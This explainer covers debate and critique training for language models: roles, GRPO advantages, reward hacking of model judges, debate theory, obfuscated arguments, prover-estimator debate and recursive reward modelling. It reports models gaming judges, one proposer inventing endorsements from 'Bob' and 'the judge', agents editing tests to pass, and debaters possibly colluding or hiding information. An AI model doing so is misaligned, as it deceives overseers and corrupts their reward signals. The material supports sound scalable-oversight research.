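# Debate and Critique Training for Language Models: Roles, Critics and Frozen Judges

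## The basic setup and the problem it addresses

Debate and critique training is a family of methods for training language models in which one model produces an answer, another criticises it, and a judge, usually a third model, decides who earns the reward. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the debate version in 2018. The methods are meant for tasks where no program can check the answers and people cannot check them well or in large enough numbers.

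Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, print several exchanges from training runs at Google DeepMind. In one of them, three positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

(x/y + y/z + z/x) + (y/x + z/y + x/z) = 8,

and the task is to find the smallest possible value of the two brackets multiplied together.

The first model, which the paper calls Alice, wrote E for the first bracket. The second bracket is then 8 − E, and the product E(8 − E) peaks at E = 4, so it is smallest when E is farthest from 4. To bound E from below, Alice treated the three ratios x/y, y/z and z/x as the roots of a cubic equation and required the derivative of that cubic to have real roots. This gives E ≥ (−3 + √105)/2, or about 3.62. Alice assumed that E reaches this bound and answered (11√105 − 81)/2, about 15.86.

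The expression does not reach the proposed minimum. The derivative must have real roots for the cubic to have three real roots, but this is not enough, and at E ≈ 3.62 the cubic has only one real root. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97, reached when two of the three ratios are equal. The wrong answer is therefore off by less than one per cent, and most of the algebra leading to it is sound.

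The second model, Bob, had 100 words to reply. It argued only that the boundary value is unattainable because the cubic has just one real root there. The judge, a smaller model, worked through the point, agreed, and ruled for Bob. In the vote the paper prints, the judge tried several ways to find the correct minimum and failed, but it could still tell that Alice's answer was wrong once Bob had pointed out the flaw.

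The judge votes eight times on each exchange. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour and Bob's is the remaining share, so six votes for Alice would give her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. If all eight votes had matched the printed one, Alice would have earned 0 and Bob 1.

Papers use different names for these roles. Here the *proposer* is the model or role that produces the answer under dispute (elsewhere the generator, the prover or Alice). The *critic* comments on that answer, usually to expose flaws. The *judge* is the model or person whose verdict sets the reward. The *policy* is the model being trained, seen as a rule that maps inputs to outputs. In the exchange above, one policy played both proposer and critic under different prompts, which is called *self-play*. That run used a *frozen judge*, meaning that the judge's weights stayed the same while the other players trained. Similarly,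 a *static critic* is prompted but not trained during the run.

### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning needs only a number for each attempt. The policy produces several responses to the same prompt, something scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, set out, the quantity that drives the change is the *advantage*:

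advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If four attempts at a problem earn 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.25, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The algorithm reinforces the first two attempts and discourages the others. Because the formula uses only the scores, the algorithm reinforces a correct solution and one that only looks correct equally if both earn 0.75.

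A lot therefore depends on where the reward comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and developers usually train a separate reward model to predict those ratings, because training needs far more scores than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model reads the output and its verdict is the reward. Kenton and colleagues find this attractive because one judge can cover many kinds of behaviour and weigh conflicting aims without a purpose-built reward function for each task. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the output, for instance by comparing a final answer with a reference answer or by running tests on code.

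Debate training with a model as judge is a form of RLAIF. It adds an opponent, whose argument the judge reads before deciding.

### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. When the judge is a language model, the errors are cases where it is wrongly convinced, so flattery, boasting and misleading claims can earn undeserved reward.

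Another exchange shows a late stage of the process, this time from a Google DeepMind run with no critic in the training. In the problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and letter 8 has been typed by lunch. The task was to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer counted the subsets of letters 1 to 7 that might still be in the pile, assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, and answered 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 may already have been typed by lunch or may arrive at any point in the afternoon. The proposer added invented endorsements from the other players to this weak argument, writing that "Bob" could find no flaws and that "the judge" followed the logic easily. The real judge repeated the argument approvingly and accepted 128.

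*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a compact numerical case.

A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on grade-school word problems with its own verdicts as the reward. In the first run, the share of solutions that passed the judge rose from 65.2 to 81.3 per cent, while the share that were correct went from 24.2 to 23.4 per cent, a difference of two problems in a test set of 256. The judge was already passing far too many solutions before training, and training widened the gap between the pass rate and the share correct. A different judge, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers in that run, 61.7 per cent compared with 34.5 per cent before. The pass rate rose in three of five runs and fell slightly in the other two, so reward hacking was common in this setup but not certain.

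The danger looks greatest when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. A judge that cannot solve the problem has no solution of its own to compare the answer with, so it has to rely on the proposer's explanation, which the proposer controls. Training also improves the policy, so a judge that starts out equally capable can soon fall behind. Kenton and colleagues found that weakening their judge further made hacking faster.

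It is less clear that the gap in ability between judge and policy matters, rather than the judge's ability alone. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking* (2026) reports a trend in the same direction within one family of models, but its only condition with a judge smaller than the policy is a poor test, since that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did. In Gao and colleagues' 2023 experiments on learned reward models, which the same paper cites, a policy of 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model about as much as one of 1.2 billion did, which suggests that the gap is not what matters. It seems fairly safe to say that weak judges are easier to hack, but not yet that a stronger policy hacks a given judge faster.

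A very capable judge might not solve the problem either. In a blog post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source is, unless something in the training process prevents this. A critic might do so. If the critic comes from the same policy as the proposer, it should improve as the proposer improves, giving the judge more help as its job gets harder. But the critic could also use its ability to fool the judge rather than inform it.

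### Tasks without an automatic check

Developers need fallible judges mainly because a program cannot score everything. Brown-Cohen and Kenton distinguish "crisp" tasks, whose success a program can verify, from "fuzzy" ones, and argue that nearly every task is partly fuzzy. For example, tests can show that code runs correctly on certain inputs, but not that another engineer could maintain it, and an agent that can edit the tests may pass them by changing them. Writing quality and open-ended research have no test suite. People cannot judge outputs as fast as training requires, because a single attempt by an agent at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

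Yet most of the experiments use mathematics or code, where answers can be checked, because researchers can hide the check from the training process and use it only for measurement. The judge sets the rewards without seeing the reference answers. The researchers then use those answers to measure *proposer accuracy*, the share of the proposer's answers that are correct, and *judge accuracy*, the share of the judge's verdicts that are correct. If reward rises while both accuracies fall, the policy is hacking the judge. On a fuzzy task, where no such check exists, researchers would see only the rising reward and couldn't tell when to stop training.

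The reference answers also allow a second run in which the program's check replaces the judge. Researchers treat this RLVR run as an approximate upper bound on what a judge without the answers could achieve.

Mathematics is an imperfect substitute for fuzzy tasks. A mathematics problem has one right answer, and a critic can often point to evidence of a flawed step. In a dispute over taste or values, a judge may find it much harder to separate a sound argument from a persuasive one, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Their setup also makes the judge's job harder in one respect, because the verdict concerns only the final answer. A judge that has spotted an error in the reasoning may still have to work out whether the answer is right. Success on competition problems is some evidence about fuzzy tasks, but settling the matter requires experiments on fuzzy tasks themselves. Because those tasks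 lack a ground truth, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, held out of training, in its place.

### Judged debate and consensus discussion

"Debate" has two meanings in research on language models, and the results for one do not carry over to the other.

During training, the debate serves to produce a reward. After training, Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only the proposer's first response and discard the critic and any later rebuttals, so users of the finished model see no debate. They therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as its pressure makes the proposer's first answer correct and honest. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues a case as hard as possible whatever the facts. They would still like better critiques than they got, since a critic that wins by being forceful may not point out subtle errors.

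The other kind, usually called *multi-agent debate*, takes place when someone uses the models. It is meant to improve the answer to the current question and leaves the models' weights unchanged. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own over one or more rounds, and choose a final answer by majority vote. The copies have no opposing goals, and no judge rewards one at another's expense, so Liu and colleagues describe the process as a search for consensus.

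Agreement between models is weaker evidence of truth than it seems. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, studied groups of models answering medical questions and found that discussion reduced the detectable contradictions between them, but their reasoning became less similar. Huang and colleagues (2024), whom Kenton and colleagues cite, found that on reasoning tasks this sort of discussion did no better than a majority vote over the same number of responses.

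Some researchers train models on such discussions. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called MACA to teach a model to prefer the reasoning that ended up on the majority side, without a judge or correct answers. In SDRL, Liu and colleagues show a model two of its own solutions to a problem and reward it if an answer checker finds that its second attempt is correct.

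Developers could combine the two uses of judged debate by training a model through debate and then occasionally running the full debate after deployment to catch bad behaviour. This works only if the critic tries to win. Two copies of a model that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to deceive the judge, so Brown-Cohen and Kenton would begin debate training before a model is misaligned enough to collude.

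### Consultancy

To find out whether a critic helps, researchers use a baseline called *consultancy*, in which one model argues for its answer to the judge and no critic replies. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) let the judge question the consultant. The 2026 training experiment at Google DeepMind used a simpler form, in which the judge reads the proposer's solution and votes. The secretary's letters come from a run of this kind.

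Consultancy uses the same task, initial policy and judge as debate but removes the opponent. The comparison is still not perfectly even, because when one policy plays both sides of a debate, roughly half of its training goes into criticism. After the same number of steps, the proposer in a debate run has had about half as much practice at solving problems as the proposer in a consultancy run.

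## The debate game and its theoretical guarantees

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side's account of the answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* that two agents compete for the verdict. Both agents see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one agent gains whatever the other loses. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the opening answers.

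The paper illustrates this with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each debater rebuts the previous statement instead of listing every merit of every destination, until the exchange reaches a point that the judge can settle. A debater who changes the subject, say by switching to Hawaii, has conceded. Because each agent chooses the argument it expects to weaken its opponent's case most, Irving and colleagues treat one line of argument between strong opponents as evidence about all the lines that nobody explored. They compare this to Go, where a novice who cannot judge a single move can still count the score at the end of a game between experts.

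The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own strategy. They also hope that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium and produce agents about as capable as those trained without any safeguard. They regard the central claim as an empirical question for each setting, and their proofs concern an idealised game.

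### Why a weak judge can settle a hard question

Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but will not go through the whole list. Alice must therefore split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks the half he disputes. They repeat this until one number is left. This is a small version of an example from Irving and colleagues.

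| Range in dispute | Alice's counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16, claimed 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16, claimed 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16, claimed 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16, claimed 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

The judge never sees the column of true counts. It only checks that Alice's two counts add up to her previous claim, so a false total forces her to give a false count for at least one half. After four splits, she is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge tests 15, finds that it is 3 × 5, and rules for Bob. Alice's best opening move is to give the true count, six, because she can then give true counts at every split and Bob has nothing false to pick.

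Sixteen numbers take four splits, about a million take twenty, and the numbers up to 2ⁿ take n, so the judge's work grows slowly as the range gets larger. But Bob must know which half is wrong, and working this out takes a great deal of computation for large ranges. The theory therefore assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

The same method works for long computations. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with no limit on time, using an amount of memory that is at most polynomial in the problem's length n, such as n² or n³. Solving one may take around 2ⁿ steps, which is too many for any judge to follow, but the contents of the memory at any one moment are short enough to write down. Alice can state what the memory holds at the end and at the halfway point, Bob can say which half contains the error, and Alice can then state what the memory holds at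 the midpoint of that half. After about n rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

Irving and colleagues derive the general result by counting turns. A judge working alone can answer questions in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one agent can offer evidence for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP, where the answer is yes if there is some x that passes the check. A completed sudoku grid, for example, is hard to find but quick to check. With an opponent who can reply, the answer is yes if there is some x such that for every reply y the judge still says yes. Each further exchange adds another "there is some … such that for every …" to the condition. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these conditions describe exactly the problems in PSPACE. So for any problem in PSPACE, there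 is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect trained models to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas a real judge has its own weaknesses. Human judges, for example, tend to accept arguments for conclusions they already believe, and may be unable to check even one step if they do not understand the words in it.

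### The MNIST experiment

The 2018 paper includes one small experiment, using the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image of a digit that is hidden from the judge. One debater names the correct digit and the other names a wrong one. They take turns revealing single non-zero pixels to the judge, up to a total of four or six, and the judge picks whichever of the two digits better fits those pixels. The debaters cannot lie about a pixel, but the one defending the wrong digit can choose pixels that mislead.

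The judge was a small neural network. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise digits from randomly chosen non-zero pixels, using the correct labels, and then kept it fixed. It identified 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels and 48.2 per cent from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

These figures apply only when the liar must name a false digit in advance. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. Some lies also worked far more often than others, particularly passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-zero pixels, which meant an honest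 debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

The experiment provides little evidence about training, because the debaters were a search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge and learned nothing from one game to the next. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't separate the effect of having an opponent from the effect of having someone who can see the image choose the pixels. The experiment does show that a fixed and rather poor judge can reach good verdicts when both sides play well. Irving and colleagues deliberately kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would have required the true labels during the game, and debate is supposed to work without them.

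### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and human judges. They had blocked several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as making an ambiguous statement early on and later picking whichever meaning suited them. To block this one, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which did not know how the debate had gone since. They could not fix one problem, which is that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. This is called an *obfuscated argument*.

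For example, take a very large number N that is the product of two different primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that N is prime. She argues that any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, divides that range in two, and claims that neither half contains a factor of N. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that one of her claims is false, but Bob can't tell which one without factoring N. If he guesses each time Alice halves the range, his chance of choosing the half with the factor twenty times in a row is about one in a million. If he chooses the wrong half at any point, the judge checks the final claim and finds that Alice is right.

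If Bob could win by saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest Bob could use the same claim to defeat a long argument that is entirely correct. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it contains a flaw that he can't locate. Checking individual steps rarely helps the judge tell the two cases apart, because almost all the steps in the flawed argument are correct too.

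Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof behind the test. They worried more about their physics debates. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones for every question they had been studying, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. To build such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After many repetitions, a debater defending a false answer has either reached something true or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano also mapped partly expanded honest arguments, with around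 30 claims each, and found that the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident in a final claim to favour the honest side.

This removes most of the benefit expected from the PSPACE result. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only answers that the debater has enough computing power to verify. The class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose answers have a proof of manageable length that a checker, possibly using randomness, can verify. A debater able to check that much could simply write out the whole proof for a model to inspect. Barnes and Christiano expect the same difficulty in amplification, a related proposal in which a person answers a hard question by splitting it up for copies of a model.

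The evidence comes from human experts on a small set of physics questions, so it doesn't show how often trained models would find the strategy. Still, the strategy worked without specially designed puzzles, and training that rewards winning would reward it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

One reply, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have the proposer write out its full reasoning instead of splitting the argument. The opponent looks for a faulty step, and a person judges only that step. The paper calls a debate doubly efficient when the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The honest side can win even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power, because the honest side can work through the written argument instead of searching an enormous tree of possible arguments.

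Their definition has two conditions that also appear in later work. *Completeness* means that when the claim under debate is true, the honest proposer wins with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does. *Soundness* means that when the claim is false, the honest opponent limits the proposer's chance of winning to at most s. The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it, and the judge can widen the gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

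For a problem that takes T steps and S units of memory, the basic theorem gives a protocol in which each debater does on the order of T log T work, the judge does on the order of S log T work, and the number of questions to a person stays constant. In the paper's example of a model that drafts contracts, a person would read a fixed number of sentences however long the contract was. Using what they have already learned, the debaters predict what a person would say about each step, so only the judge's questions take human time. Further theorems cover human judgements that vary at random, which the 2018 protocol for checking long simulations could not handle.

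Older theorems show that a weak checker can verify the claims of one very powerful prover, but they require an exact definition of what counts as correct. They fail in general when the checker has to consult a black box, such as a person's judgement. Having two debaters compete makes efficient checking possible again. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for computations that consult a black box but that a single prover can still handle.

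However, the protocol requires someone to write out an argument detailed enough that a person could check all of it, given the time. For a large piece of software, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. Much expert knowledge does not exist in that form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that developers keep running the protocol after deployment and trust an answer only if the opponent finds no flaw.

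### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) later returns to splitting claims into subclaims, but replaces the critic with an *estimator*. The estimator only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and does not have to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the *prover*, has to show that these probabilities are wrong.

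The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover declares the estimator's probability for the current claim too high, too low or about right. It then breaks the claim into a small number of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. A random draw from these probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and hence whether the current claim does.
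4. The prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it did not. It then picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw.

The prover's reward in each round is

weight × direction × (outcome − estimate),

where the direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right", and the outcome is 1 if the claim holds and 0 if it does not. The estimator receives the negative of this. The prover also gets a small reward at the start, which depends on how far the estimator's first probability agrees with its answer.

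Suppose the estimator gave a claim in the last round a probability of 0.9, and the prover calls this too high. If a person finds the claim false, the prover earns −1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.9. If the person finds it true, the prover loses 0.1. If one in ten such claims is false, the prover averages 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. It can average more than 0 only by using information that the estimator's probabilities leave out.

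This protocol handles the factoring example. Alice, the prover, divides the range into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob, the estimator, knows that one does but not which, so he gives each claim a probability of 0.9. Alice doesn't know which one either, so she can't pick out an interval where Bob is badly wrong. If she splits one of the intervals into ten again, Bob can answer 0.99 for each part, and his error on a true claim shrinks to 0.01. The estimator therefore wins even though nobody can find the flaw, whereas in ordinary recursive debate the prover would win.

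The rule also creates a danger for honest provers, because an estimator could defeat a correct argument by spreading small doubts over many subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the argument to be *stable*. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The smaller ρ is, the less the conclusion depends on any particular piece of evidence.

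For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, is enough to overturn the majority. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 probability of being reversed and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. By contrast, suppose a proof has 100 steps that all have to be right. Picking one step at random to be wrong gives each step an error probability of 1/100, yet the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 100.

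Under these definitions, completeness means that a prover that knows the right answer to the question and to every subclaim in a stable breakdown of it can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, where d is the depth of the debate. This is possible because the weights grow by a factor of ρ each round. As a result, when an estimator that has been giving false probabilities has to give a true one, or the debate reaches the human judgement, the prover wins back more than it has lost.

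Soundness covers the dishonest case. For every prover strategy there is an estimator, needing not much more computation than the prover, that limits the prover's average reward to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is an error that more computation can reduce. A prover that is right 60 per cent of the time can therefore expect little more than 60 per cent of what an always-correct prover could secure. This holds even when the argument is unstable and full of hidden flaws. If a true claim has only unstable arguments behind it, the protocol rejects it, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

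"Not much more computation" holds only if each step is small, because the size of the estimator grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per step. This factor is about 33,000 with five subclaims and about a billion with ten. The reward gap between honesty and dishonesty also shrinks quickly with depth. At ρ = 4 and d = 3, the guaranteed reward is 1/256. The protocol saves work over a full written argument only when ρ is much smaller than q, which means each conclusion must have much more evidence than it needs.

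Mathematical proofs may be a poor fit for this reason. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep prover-estimator debate for looser, empirical ones. This makes the theory somewhat harder to test, since so many of the training experiments use mathematics.

The 2025 preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem. The definition given above is the corrected one from the 2026 version.

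### From equilibria to trained models

All these theorems describe what good players would do, but training may not produce such players. Irving and colleagues recognized this problem in 2018 and described one way training could cycle. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. They knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge to optimal play, and they had no firm argument that near-optimal play would be close to honest.

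Prover-estimator debate narrows the gap in one respect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the prover knows the answers and has stable arguments on nearly all questions, it answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at every approximate *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In this kind of equilibrium, one player (here the prover) commits to a strategy first and the other gives its best response. The small number ε depends on how closely the conditions hold.

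However, the proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting the estimator wherever the prover could distinguish its probabilities from the truth, and each correction requires access to the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that nobody can run this procedure. In practice, gradient descent on debate rewards would have to find such an estimator another way, and the theorem gives no reason to think it will.

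Guan and Hou (2026) tried this in *When Debate Fails*, training a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. Both models started from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about one billion parameters. Stronger language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator at every iteration to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's labels. They trained the prover every fifth iteration with GRPO, for up to 100 iterations.

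The estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover's KL divergence, which measures how far a model has moved from its starting point, remained almost flat. Runs with 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no steady learning. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 even though it had access to the passage.

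Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies, some of which exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but their training curves fit a simpler account in which the prover hardly changed. They also argue that the failure is structural and not a matter of scale, which is hard to accept on the evidence. The theory assumes a prover that can break a claim into relevant parts and knows whether those parts are true, and these models couldn't reliably break claims down that way. The estimator failed even though it had labels for individual subclaims, which made its task easier than in the protocol, where there is only a single human judgement at the end. The debates were shallow, and Guan and Hou did not test for obfuscated arguments. Their result shows that the incentives do not teach small models to play the game from scratch, but it leaves open what would happen with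 models that can already play it.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raise a more basic difficulty, which is that debaters in training don't know how the judge decides. Earlier theory assumes they do. In training they have to learn it from verdicts, one question at a time, without ever seeing the true answers. Lechner and colleagues count the wrong answers the proposer gives during this learning.

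They first show that the obvious objective, minimising the critic's worst-case number of losses, can fail. In their example, one yes-or-no question recurs and the proposer has two possible arguments. If it uses the decisive argument, the judge gives the true answer whatever the critic replies. If it uses the weak one, the judge gives whichever answer the critic names. The proposer doesn't know which argument is which, so it picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps both until it loses. The objective gives the critic no reason to prefer any reply, because in the worst case the proposer is right and uses the decisive argument every time. A critic that always repeats the proposer's answer therefore counts as optimal. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. This critic then agrees, the judge accepts the answer, and the error is never corrected.

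As a remedy, Lechner and colleagues propose scoring the critic on *regret*, which here counts only the losses it could have avoided. A critic that always names the opposite answer then has zero regret. Against this critic, the proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average before settling on the truth.

Even when regret is the objective, opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. Lechner and colleagues construct a class of judges for which opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. They suggest that developers explore training with cooperating agents. But their cooperating debaters already share the goal of finding the right answer, and the purpose of debate training is to instill that goal. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents for honesty but rejected the idea because, without an independent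 definition of honesty, the agents could collude on a consistent set of lies.

The result about unreliable judges seems more important for practice. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, k false labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that in learning through debate, k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d, where d is the number of mistakes the learner would make with a perfect judge. A few wrong verdicts can therefore cause many mistakes on a hard problem, where d is large. These are worst cases built from artificial judges who give yes-or-no verdicts, and language models may not face judges this adversarial. But reward hacking can make a model judge's wrong verdicts more common as training goes on.

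These gaps matter most to anyone who wants to use debate to justify deploying a system. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, outlines one. According to Guan and Hou, the sketch asks developers to fine-tune a pre-trained language model through a debate process that satisfies the theoretical requirements. For prover-estimator debate, this would mean a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims and can find stable arguments, together with training that brings both players close to equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who share an author with the sketch, say that it still has many gaps, including systematic errors in human judgement and debaters that hide information in their subclaims.

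*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for justifying a system's safety only after development. Safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. A developer who did this with debate would need a way to tell during training whether the requirements hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose watching the prover's average reward, which should fall below a known threshold if the prover cannot support its answers with stable arguments that it understands. But the threshold applies only if the estimator is close to its best response. Against a weak estimator, a prover could earn a high reward with wrong answers.

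## Recursive reward modelling, self-critique and critiques of critiques

Debate relies on an opponent that gains when the proposer loses. Another family of proposals is to train models to help a person evaluate work that the person could not evaluate alone, without such a contest.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts from ordinary reward modelling, as in RLHF, where the user gives feedback throughout training. This works only if the user can evaluate the results. People can't evaluate the results of some tasks because the output is too technical (machine code), too complex (a corporate network) or slow to show its effects (a new gene released into an ecosystem).

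Leike and colleagues propose repeating reward modelling on progressively harder tasks, with each trained agent helping the user evaluate the next. The first agent learns an easy task from feedback the user gives without help. It then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and the second helps with a third. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to evaluate, so the scheme assumes that evaluating a result is usually easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues admit that this assumption fails for bare yes-or-no answers, since checking a "yes" can take as much work as finding it, but they think it holds if the user also asks for an explanation.

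Suppose a developer wants a model to write 200-page reports on whether a city should build a flood barrier. An expert would need weeks to check one report, and training requires ratings of many reports.

At the first level, the developer trains assistants on small parts of the checking. One assistant checks whether the source cited for a sentence in the report supports that sentence. Another redoes the cost calculations, and another summarises chapters. A person can check any of this work in a few minutes, so ordinary reward modelling is enough to train these assistants.

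At the second level, a person rates whole reports with the assistants' help. The person sees the unsupported sentences, the sums that don't add up and the chapter summaries, and checks anything suspicious before giving a score. A reward model learns from these scores and is used to train the report writer. The trained writer could then help someone evaluate a harder piece of work, such as the city's thirty-year building plan.

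Leike and colleagues give the example of evaluating a fantasy novel with the help of assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. They stress that the checks must cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks the age of the sources, the writer of the flood report can earn full marks with outdated data, and training will favour old data whenever it makes for a tidier argument. They suggest training one agent to divide the evaluation into parts and another to point out what the division leaves out, which helps only if the second agent notices something the first missed.

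### Critiques as help for human evaluators

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested an early step of such a scheme, with written critiques as the assistance. Its models were from the GPT-3 generation, so its results are weak evidence of what current models can do, but later work still uses its framing of the problem.

The task was to summarise one aspect of a passage. In one example, a narrator describes a quiet king who does all the work himself, and ends by thanking "Minecraft Steve". The question is where the story is set. The answer given is a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game.

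Contractors first wrote questions and summaries for more than 2,000 stories, encyclopedia entries and web articles, which were used to train a model to summarise. The contractors then rated the model's summaries and wrote critiques of them, each describing one flaw, starting with the most severe. In the last round, they marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. After each round, Saunders and colleagues trained a model on all the data so far, teaching it to imitate people without using reinforcement learning. The same model wrote both summaries and critiques.

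In the main experiment, labellers listed as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was. The summary came from the model, a person doing the task honestly, or a person who had planted a flaw that was hard to spot.

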